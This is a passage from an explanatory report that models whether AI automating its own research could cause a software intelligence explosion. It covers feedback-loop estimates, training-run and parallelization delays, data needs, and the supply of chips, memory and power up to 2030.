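Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges he considers consistent with published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are too rough. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, since it had the lower return in 80% of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome,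 more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

The biggest omission from Tadepalli's model is experiment compute. The model's return on efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. If fixed experiment compute reduced labour's weight to 0.55 and experiments still needed as much compute, the return would fall to about 0.59. An omission that could have the opposite effect is AI that judges research directions better than any human, which the model includes only as an efficiency gain on that task.

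The capability result also assumes that long tasks are the ones that are hard to automate. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues instead that AI can do any work people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the essential work between tasks, which nobody knows how to write down. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write almost all their code but ship products only moderately faster. If he is right, the human share of research could stop shrinking even as time horizons keep growing.

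Tadepalli's results look more favourable to an explosion than Cunningham and colleagues' because the two papers cover different stages. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI adds to research now, while Tadepalli asks what would happen after AI had taken over nearly all of it, if past trends continued. So the loop could be too weak today but strong enough later. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though some tasks always need people, and in Eth and Davidson's, a fully automated laboratory can still slow down.

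### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

A narrow acceleration is possible because the loop needs only the abilities that help AI improve algorithms. Many of these are easy to check, for example by measuring whether a training program reaches its target with less compute. Much of mathematics and coding is also easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term AI is more likely to accelerate on such tasks than across the whole economy.

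The acceleration might spread beyond the tasks that benchmarks measure. An AI pursuing better benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples or keep learning after deployment, and these would help with almost everything.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found a clear acceleration in solutions to mathematical problems, although a reliable historical baseline was hard to construct. It found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including data compression, computer chess and the training of a small language model. AI had contributed to at least two of these efforts. The lack of clear acceleration in algorithms is a problem for the narrow-acceleration account, because the loop depends on faster algorithms, and they are among the easiest results to check.

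Progress could also come in the growth spurts described earlier. Suppose training uses two processes that initially require equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one. At first, a 10% gain in that process's efficiency makes training as a whole about 5% more efficient. Once the process is nine times as efficient as it was, another 10% gain adds only about 1%. The loop is then a fifth as strong as at the start, although training as a whole is only 1.8 times as efficient.

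Spurts could also follow the release of new AI models. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples from a tree. Each generation of AI can reach only to a certain height, quickly picks the apples below it, and then finds little more. In this model, each generation therefore brings a single jump in progress, whereas standard models predict that better AI permanently speeds progress up. After the jump, spending on human researchers becomes worthwhile again.

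An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible, fits this pattern. People involved in the project estimate that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run, so another might get further.

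If agents generally run out of ideas this early, a second feedback loop also matters less, because extra AI labour achieves little once the agents have found everything they can. In this loop, better methods for running models let the same chips supply more AI labour, which could in principle push the total strength of the feedback above 1 even when the main loop alone is below 1. Further loops, in which AI earns money for chips or helps to make them, depend on how fast hardware can grow.

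### Does later evidence change the 9% figure?

Evidence about the same period mostly points to a lower figure. Kwa estimated from merged code that the labour uplift in the spring of 2026 was 2.5 rather than 4. That is about 6% a point over the same 16 points, or 3% after allowing for labour's weight in research.

By October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast. A 12-fold gain since early 2025 would average at least 15% per point only if that model scored no more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 had already scored 16 points above it, and the October model was presumably better, so the long-run average is probably still below the 15% threshold.

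Recent points could be worth much more than the average. The reported uplift tripled between the spring survey and October. If the models gained ten points over that period, each point added about 11%. If they gained seven or fewer, each added at least 15%. After allowing for labour's weight, they would have to have gained about four or fewer for each point to add that much. But staff estimates are weak evidence, and the two surveys may have asked about different things.

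METR's assessment is better evidence that AI is speeding up research. But Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned it, which limits its value as an outside check. METR also measured a change in pace, which does not show how strong the loop is. A loop of 0.56 could eventually double the pace of progress, but so could a stronger loop on the way to runaway acceleration, or a single jump of the apple-picking kind.

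Laboratories could distinguish these cases by measuring research productivity with each new model while keeping staff, chips and tasks the same. If the gain per index point kept rising from one model to the next, the loop would be getting stronger. If each new model brought a burst of improvements that soon ran out, the apple-picking account would fit better. Until someone publishes such measurements, 9% is best treated as a rough average for 2025 and early 2026, and probably a high one. It is weak evidence about the models that laboratories are using now.

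## Delays that more researchers cannot remove

A laboratory has to train a new model before it can benefit from many algorithmic improvements, and some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. Even millions of AI researchers couldn't remove these delays. The growth equation leaves them out, because it assumes that better algorithms help with research as soon as someone finds them and that enough extra labour can make progress as fast as we like.

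### Training runs and the cost of shortening them

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI found in 2025 that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

This growth has an economic limit. A developer largely commits to its methods and chips when a run begins, so one that starts later can use better ones. Suppose better methods and chips raise the effective compute from each day of training at a continuous rate g per year. A run that lasts T years and has to finish by a given date then produces effective compute proportional to

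T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, so g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4. The longest worthwhile run is then about 8.6 months, a length that training runs would reach around 2027 if the trend continued. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give about a month. Faster progress would therefore give laboratories a reason to shorten their runs.

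Halving the length of a training run on a fixed number of chips halves its compute. If past models are a guide, this should lower the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The table shows what a laboratory would lose by shortening a 90-day run, and how long algorithmic progress would take to make up the loss if algorithms improve threefold a year or ten times as fast.

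| Length of run | Capability lost | Time to recover at today's pace | Time to recover at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 4.5 points | 8 months | 3 weeks |
| 9 days | 15 points | 2 years | 11 weeks |
| 1 day | 29 points | 4 years | 5 months |

The nine-day run would give up almost as much as separates Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8.

During a software intelligence explosion, a laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of training smarter models. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow the acceleration. Its best guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the laboratory also has to halve the length of its training runs, which takes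 a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% more doublings of efficiency. The effect is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

The delay is also longer if full automation comes suddenly, while training runs still take months. Forethought simulated this case with algorithms whose efficiency initially doubles every two to six weeks. The table gives how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the equations, a point real AI would never reach.

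| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long in these simulations. Part of the slowdown comes from the modelling choice to give research only half the compute in the versions with retraining. The much smaller estimate of 20% assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so runs are already short when AI takes over all the research.

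Some improvements don't require a new model. A laboratory can improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, give it better tools or find cheaper ways to run it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go, and they found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

### The minimum time for a training step

A laboratory with money could also shorten a run by using more chips, but only up to a point. Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model makes predictions about a batch of text, and the chips work out how to adjust its parameters. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so it has to wait. Within a step, the data also pass through the network's layers in order, and the corrections pass back through them in reverse. The shortest possible run is therefore

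number of steps × minimum time per step

Extra chips can share the work within a step by splitting up the batch, the network or its individual layers, but they have to exchange results. Dividing the work more finely leaves each chip with less arithmetic, while the delay for each message stays about the same. Eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for each other's results.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the largest training run that a laboratory could finish in three months. With the chips and methods of 2024, moving data starts to leave chips idle in runs above about 10^28 FLOP, around a hundred times the largest run at the time. Better connections between chips could raise that limit at most a hundredfold. At about 10^31 FLOP, the unavoidable delays alone fill the three months, so no number of chips could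 finish the run on time.

Going further would require changing the training methods. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, and networks with fewer, wider layers would make each step shorter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that both may be difficult. Beyond a certain batch size, for example, adding more text to each step does little to reduce the number of steps.

We can use their limit to make a rough estimate for smaller runs, assuming that the batch size and number of layers stay the same and that the amount of training text grows with the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla study recommends. A run of 10^29 FLOP then needs a tenth as many steps as one of 10^31, so it takes at least about nine days. Buying more chips would not let a laboratory finish it in a week.

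This limit matters less in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips is fixed and runs get shorter because they need less compute. Under the same assumptions, a 100-day run of 10^29 FLOP would have to shrink to less than a day before the minimum time per step became the main constraint.

Reasoning training involves another wait, because a model has to finish an attempt at a task before anyone can score it. If each attempt takes an hour and training needs 1,000 rounds in sequence, training takes about six weeks. Laboratories can overlap some rounds, but the model then learns from attempts by slightly outdated versions of itself.

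A minimum time for each generation of AI would still allow very fast progress. If every generation took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would improve about 4,000-fold in a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sketches a possible path in which growth accelerates while automation shortens each generation, settles into a fast but steady exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as AI approaches some other limit. Some feedback loops are much shorter than a training run, since an AI might redesign the software around itself in seconds. But these loops would probably run out of improvements quickly if the model stayed the same.

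### How far research can be divided

The growth equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year's research takes a little over two hours. Trammell (2026), who heads economics research at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that such extrapolations are implausible. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

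He therefore adds another quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work together on one project, are an example. The amount of effective research is then whichever is smaller, the research labour available (L) or the amount that current technology can use at once (S). In the notation of the growth equation, this gives

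Ȧ/A = min(L, S)^λ / A^β

After full automation on fixed chips, L grows in step with A. If S grows at least as fast, it never becomes a constraint and the earlier results still hold. If S grows more slowly than L but fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If S grows only just fast enough to offset that difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

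With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, small differences in S decide between these outcomes:

| Growth of S | Change in the growth rate at each doubling of A |
|---|---|
| In step with A | +7% |
| As A^0.9 | +3% |
| As A^0.83 | 0 |

Trammell's main result gives a condition for delay, but he doesn't estimate how long the delay would last. That depends on how much research labour today's technology can absorb and how quickly that limit rises. Researchers have barely studied either question. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than difficulty in dividing the work. This might change if automation increased research labour very suddenly.

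The result also depends on treating S as a strict limit, beyond which additional researchers add nothing, though in practice they might add a little. AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in S. But copies of one model tend to think alike, so they may all pursue the same ideas. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

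Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, for a fixed time. If a thousand agents found little more than a hundred did, researchers could test whether better coordination tools helped. Fixing the time is important because even a single agent's progress slows as it uses up the easy improvements.

### A million copies or a thousandfold speed

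Making a researcher think a thousand times faster is different from running a million copies at normal speed. Suppose a project has ten rounds, each of which needs a week of thinking followed by a one-day experiment. Each round depends on the result of the last, and researchers can't divide up the thinking within a round.

| Who does the research | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
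| One person | 70 days | 10 days | 80 days |
| A million copies | 70 days | 10 days | 80 days |
| One researcher, a thousand times faster | 100 minutes | 10 days | Just over 10 days |

The copies could try a million different approaches and would probably get a better result, but no sooner. The fast researcher finishes almost eight times sooner, with experiments taking up nearly all of the project's time. In practice, copies can divide up some of the thinking, so the difference is usually smaller.

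Faster thinking helps most where research is hard to divide among many researchers. It shortens chains of reasoning, and a few fast researchers have less to coordinate than a million slow ones. It doesn't directly shorten training runs or speed up messages between chips, but either fast researchers or a large number of copies can reduce those delays by finding more efficient training methods.

Running more copies of an AI researcher will probably be much easier than making each copy faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that amounts to a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this figure is uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction.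 The estimate assumes that AI with expert research ability would need about as much compute to run as current models.

Each of these AI researchers would be only moderately fast. If a person's eight-hour workday corresponds to 500,000 tokens, a model that writes 100 tokens a second would finish the same work in about 83 minutes, roughly six times as fast. Working a thousand times as fast as a person would require about 17,000 tokens a second. Adding chips would increase the speed only to a limited extent, because a language model normally has to finish each token before it starts the next.

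### Waiting for data

A lack of suitable data could also delay AI progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers already avoid this limit with reasoning training. AI research also allows quick tests, but fields such as biology may depend on slow or expensive feedback from the real world.

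In a 2026 essay, Forethought argues that the need for new data would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Developers now improve their data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their skills, but this won't work once AI surpasses the experts. AI would also have to learn methods it had just invented, without the millions of human-written explanations and examples it learns today's methods from. It could produce its own training material, but this would take time and compute.

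Forethought mainly argues that data problems should lengthen each stage by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each stage 50% longer, the stages take six months and six weeks, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if such problems made the whole intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

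This argument works only if the handicap doesn't grow much from one stage to the next. In the example with a return to research of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before, so a handicap that grew by 8% per doubling would stop the acceleration. A faster explosion could withstand a larger increase. Forethought gives good reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but has no measurements of it.

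To learn other jobs, AI would need more data from outside the laboratory, though perhaps not much more time. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought expects that by then AI will need only about as much experience as a person does to learn a job, and guesses that it could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Companies might refuse to share the recordings because their data give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought thinks most would eventually agree if the AI trained on their data worked only for them, although learning separately from each company would take longer.

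## The supply of AI chips

A software intelligence explosion would by definition run on existing hardware, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth can last only as long as the companies in the supply chain all expand together, because a shortage at any step holds up the finished chips.

### From design to server

A few companies design nearly all AI chips (also called accelerators). According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei for the rest. Designers largely determine how much each chip can do, but they don't limit how many are made, because factories can use a finished design for any number of chips.

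Factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the most advanced chip designs. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, so its output could eventually limit the supply of advanced chips. It doesn't seem to be the tightest limit at present. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC, which manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it works with its toolmakers well in advance. That forecast would not cover a sudden decision to build twice as many factories as planned.

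TSMC prints processors on silicon discs called wafers, which are 300 mm across and each yield dozens of AI processors. The industry names its manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Recent AI chips use the 3 nm and 5 nm families. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices to work out how many wafers it makes. By this estimate, world output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025.

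The same method gives a rough figure for the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion, and 3 nm and 5 nm chips brought in 61% of its wafer revenue, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). If wafer prices and wafers' share of revenue have not changed since 2025, TSMC made about 1.3 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in the quarter, roughly a third more than a year earlier. If prices have risen, the growth was smaller. TSMC also made its first large batches of 2 nm wafers and expects to double its 2 nm output in 2027.

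New wafer capacity takes years to add. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that a factory takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full output, as TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports. Developing a new process, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Upgrading an existing plant takes only about two years by Epoch AI's estimate, and TSMC is converting some 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers. TSMC's second Arizona factory should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3 nm factory in Tainan, announced in October 2026, should follow in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*.

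A processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, placed beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Sales of HBM roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Memory is also the most expensive part of an accelerator, and Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% to 63% over those two years.

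TSMC then joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring called an interposer. Capacity for this advanced packaging process, known as CoWoS, has grown much faster than wafer production. Analysts estimate that it was 35,000 to 40,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000. The research firm TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*.

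Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the accelerators on boards and build them into servers. Futurum Group, a consultancy, lists slow growth in assembly as a constraint on supply, but the delay at this stage seems to be months at most. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. If hardware typically started running three months after it was sold, about a fifth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running at that point.

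### The memory shortage

Memory is probably the scarcest input to AI chips in late 2026; two years earlier it was packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98% to 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the winter of 2024–25. As TSMC expanded, their share of that capacity fell to 84% by the end of 2025, but their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and that large customers had offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its lithography machines.

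Prices since then also suggest that memory makers had little spare capacity. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price must therefore have been about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Memory makers with spare capacity would have responded to such a price rise by increasing shipments by far more than 4%.

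The market researcher IDC reported in December that AI orders and long-term supply agreements take about half of the world's capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory used for storage, leaving less for other buyers (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More as AI's Memory Hunger Squeezes*). IDC expects no relief from the shortage until late 2028. It forecasts that smartphone shipments will fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

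These figures cover all kinds of memory, so they don't prove that HBM limits the supply of AI chips. AI companies could be getting all the memory they want while phone makers go without. Delivery times for AI chips are more direct evidence. They did not shorten in the first half of 2026, even though packaging was catching up. TrendForce expected the packaging shortfall to shrink from about 20% to 10% over the year, and TechSoda attributes the continuing delays to the allocation of HBM.

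Other steps are still short of capacity. TSMC's managers told analysts in July that packaging remained short, and in October Wei said the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

Unlike HBM, leading-edge logic wafers, which carry processors, mostly go to uses other than AI. AI used only 10% to 12% of them in 2025, so AI companies could get more by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. The memory shortage may help them do this. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) forecasts that memory prices will reduce shipments of phone processors by nearly 20% in 2026. That would leave TSMC with fewer phone chips to make, though the capacity freed at the leading edge is probably less than 20%, since cheap phones are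 suffering most and many of them use older processes.

Switching a production line from phones to AI is also much faster than building a new one. TSMC finishes a processor roughly 10 to 16 weeks before the complete accelerator ships. If the designs are ready and there is enough memory and packaging, reallocating wafers could therefore produce more AI chips within months. Epoch AI expects leading-edge wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to the 3 nm process that phones already use heavily.

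### More wafers, a larger share and better chips

The AI chips installed in 2025 had about 2.7 times the total computing power of those installed in 2024. This growth came from factories making more wafers, a larger share of those wafers going to AI, and chips that do more with the same silicon. Epoch AI estimates that AI's share of leading-edge wafers rose from 7.1% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025.

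| Source of growth, 2024 to 2025 | Factor | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| More leading-edge wafers | 1.53× | 43% |
| Larger share of wafers going to AI | 1.41× | 35% |
| More computing power per wafer | 1.25× | 22% |
| All three | 2.7× | 100% |

The last factor is what remains after accounting for the other two, so any errors in them affect it too. Epoch AI's estimates of AI's share vary somewhat. If the share had not risen, the gain per wafer would have to be 1.76-fold.

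The gain per wafer is smaller than the usually cited gain in performance per chip, which has been about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Much of the difference is because newer chips are larger. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two big processor dies in one package, while the earlier Hopper generation used one. This doubles the performance per chip without increasing the computing power from each wafer.

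Counting arithmetic operations can also understate progress. Running AI agents depends heavily on how fast chips can move data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total capacity of the world's AI chips to move data grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The growth in capacity to move data may matter more to a laboratory that wants to run more AI researchers.

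These three sources of growth differ in how long they can continue. AI's share of leading-edge wafers can rise at most tenfold from its 2025 level. If it kept growing 1.41-fold a year, AI would use half of these wafers in less than five years and all of them in less than seven. The limit on memory is closer. The four American designers already buy almost all HBM, and part of the increase in their share came from other AI companies, after export controls cut off Chinese buyers in December 2024. Memory makers can still convert ordinary DRAM production to HBM, but if AI already takes half of all memory capacity, this can at most double AI's share.

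Once AI takes most of the leading-edge output, only new factories and better chips can add to yearly production. At 2025's rates, production would then grow 1.9-fold a year (1.53 from new factories × 1.25 from better chips) instead of 2.7-fold. If wafer output grew only 20% a year, production would grow 1.5-fold. Chips can keep improving for some time, but one source of improvement has nearly run out. Developers used to double a chip's speed by halving the number of bits in each number it handled. They have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

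A single laboratory can also gain compute by taking chips from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. Their compute could grow faster than the world's stock until then, but no faster afterwards.

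### From packaging wafers to operations

If TSMC's packaging capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 100,000 wafers a month during 2026, the midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI uses, it will package about 1.02 million wafers that year. Morgan Stanley's estimate that Nvidia will take 595,000 wafers, or 60% of the total, implies a similar total of 990,000, based on the figures in Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* With TrendForce's higher forecast, the total would be 1.2 million.

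The four large designers used about 87% of packaging capacity in 2025. The same share of 1.02 million is 890,000 wafers. The number of accelerators on each one depends on their size. A Blackwell chip has two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks that each measure 11 by 11 mm. With some space between the parts, its interposer covers roughly 2,800 square millimetres, and about 16 rectangles of that size fit on a round 300 mm wafer. If one in 16 fails, 15 remain:

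890,000 wafers × 15 accelerators ≈ 13 million accelerators

Researchers often count computing power in H100-equivalents, after the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* compares chips by how many operations on 8-bit numbers they can do per second, and finds that Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. Blackwell chips are similar, so 13 million accelerators come to about 31 million H100-equivalents. This is close to the estimate from sales data, since the world added around 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 2.5-fold growth would make that 33 million in 2026.

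An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 such operations per second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. If all of the year's chips ran for a full year at their maximum speed, they would perform

31 million × 2 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^30 operations

Real workloads reach only part of the maximum. At a third of the maximum, the total is about 6.5 × 10^29 operations. A company that used a tenth of these chips for a three-month training run could perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations. This is slightly more than the level at which moving data starts to leave chips idle, according to the 2024 calculation described earlier.

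A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may keep production below this figure. The newest Blackwell model, the B300, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 13 million B300s would need about 3.8 billion gigabytes. Epoch AI uses a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte for an older generation of HBM. At that price, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 amounted to 2.3 to 2.9 billion gigabytes, enough for 8 to 10 million B300s. Memory makers would have to raise HBM output by roughly 30% to 65% in 2026 to match packaging capacity, and by more if newer memory costs more per gigabyte. The required increase would be smaller if some of the chips carried less memory.

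### Forecasts to 2030

TSMC has given the clearest forecast of any manufacturer. In January 2026 it expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029 (MarketBeat, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). By July it expected faster growth but gave no new number (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). TSMC has since raised its forecast for total revenue growth in 2026 from slightly above 40% to 44% (Chen, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, 2026).

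Compute grows faster than revenue because performance per dollar has roughly doubled every 2.5 years, or risen about 1.32-fold a year. If TSMC's AI revenue grows 57% a year and each dollar buys 1.32 times as much computing as the year before, new compute roughly doubles each year. That is slower than the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI measures in recent sales. Growth may already be slowing, though Epoch AI finds that the slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Rubin had not yet appeared in Nvidia's sales figures in July.

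A small difference in annual growth leads to very different stocks of chips by 2030. The table starts from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and doesn't subtract chips that wear out. The last column assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.32 times as much computing as the year before.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in new compute | Stock at end of 2030 (H100-equivalents) | Spending in 2030 compared with 2026 |
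|---|---|---|---|
| Recent sales trend continues | 2.5× | 2.2 billion | 13× |
| TSMC's January forecast, extended by a year | 2.1× | 1 billion | 6× |
| AI's share of wafers stops rising, other 2025 trends continue | 1.9× | 700 million | 4× |
| As above, but wafer output grows only 20% a year | 1.5× | 280 million | 1.7× |

The first row is hard to believe unless the economy is transformed. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Thirteen times that would be more than a tenth of current world output. Leading laboratories have been growing even faster, at about fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer take over chips from others, investment would have to more than double every year to sustain that pace. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

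Older forecasts of chip supply now look low. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that factories could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for AI training by 2030, as The Decoder reported. That figure counts only chips used for training, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will pass 100 million H100-equivalents during 2027. In the same study, Epoch AI expected electricity to limit the growth of training runs first, and chip production second.

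Forecasters agree more about the next two years, because output until about 2028 depends mostly on factories already built or under construction. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, IDC expects no relief for memory buyers until late 2028, and in the spring TSMC's Wei expected wafer supply to stay tight for about three years. TSMC is planning for strong demand beyond that. It will spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, and it is building 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere over the next several years. It has not published a budget for 2027, but 张 collects analysts' forecasts of $75 billion to $90 billion. Even $90 billion would add few wafers before 2029 if TSMC spent it on entirely new factories.

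## Electricity and data centre construction

An accelerator cannot run without a building, cooling and a steady supply of electricity. Developers can arrange all three while the chips are still in production, but in the United States getting a grid connection often takes longer than building the data centre.

### From the chip to the grid

Accelerators use about 40% of a data centre's power. Epoch AI estimates that a server of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators needs 1.53 times as much power as the accelerators alone, because it also contains ordinary processors and the links between chips. Network switches and management computers multiply that by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by about another 1.4 at peak, so the whole facility needs about 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 times the accelerators' own power.

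A data centre in Abilene, Texas, gives a figure in watts. It is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), each of its eight buildings holds 50,000 Blackwell accelerators, and the whole site is designed for 1.2 gigawatts (GW), or 1.2 billion watts. That is 3,000 watts per accelerator, which the ratios above divide up as follows:

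| What the power supplies | Watts per accelerator |
|---|---|
| The accelerator alone | 1,230 |
| Its share of the server | 1,880 |
| Its share of all computing equipment | 2,140 |
| Its share of the whole facility | 3,000 |

One gigawatt therefore runs about 333,000 Blackwell accelerators. Each can do about 5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If a training run uses 30% of that maximum for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), it performs

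333,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about eight times the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run as of October 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes slightly less power per accelerator, which gives about 370,000 accelerators per gigawatt and roughly 10% more training compute.

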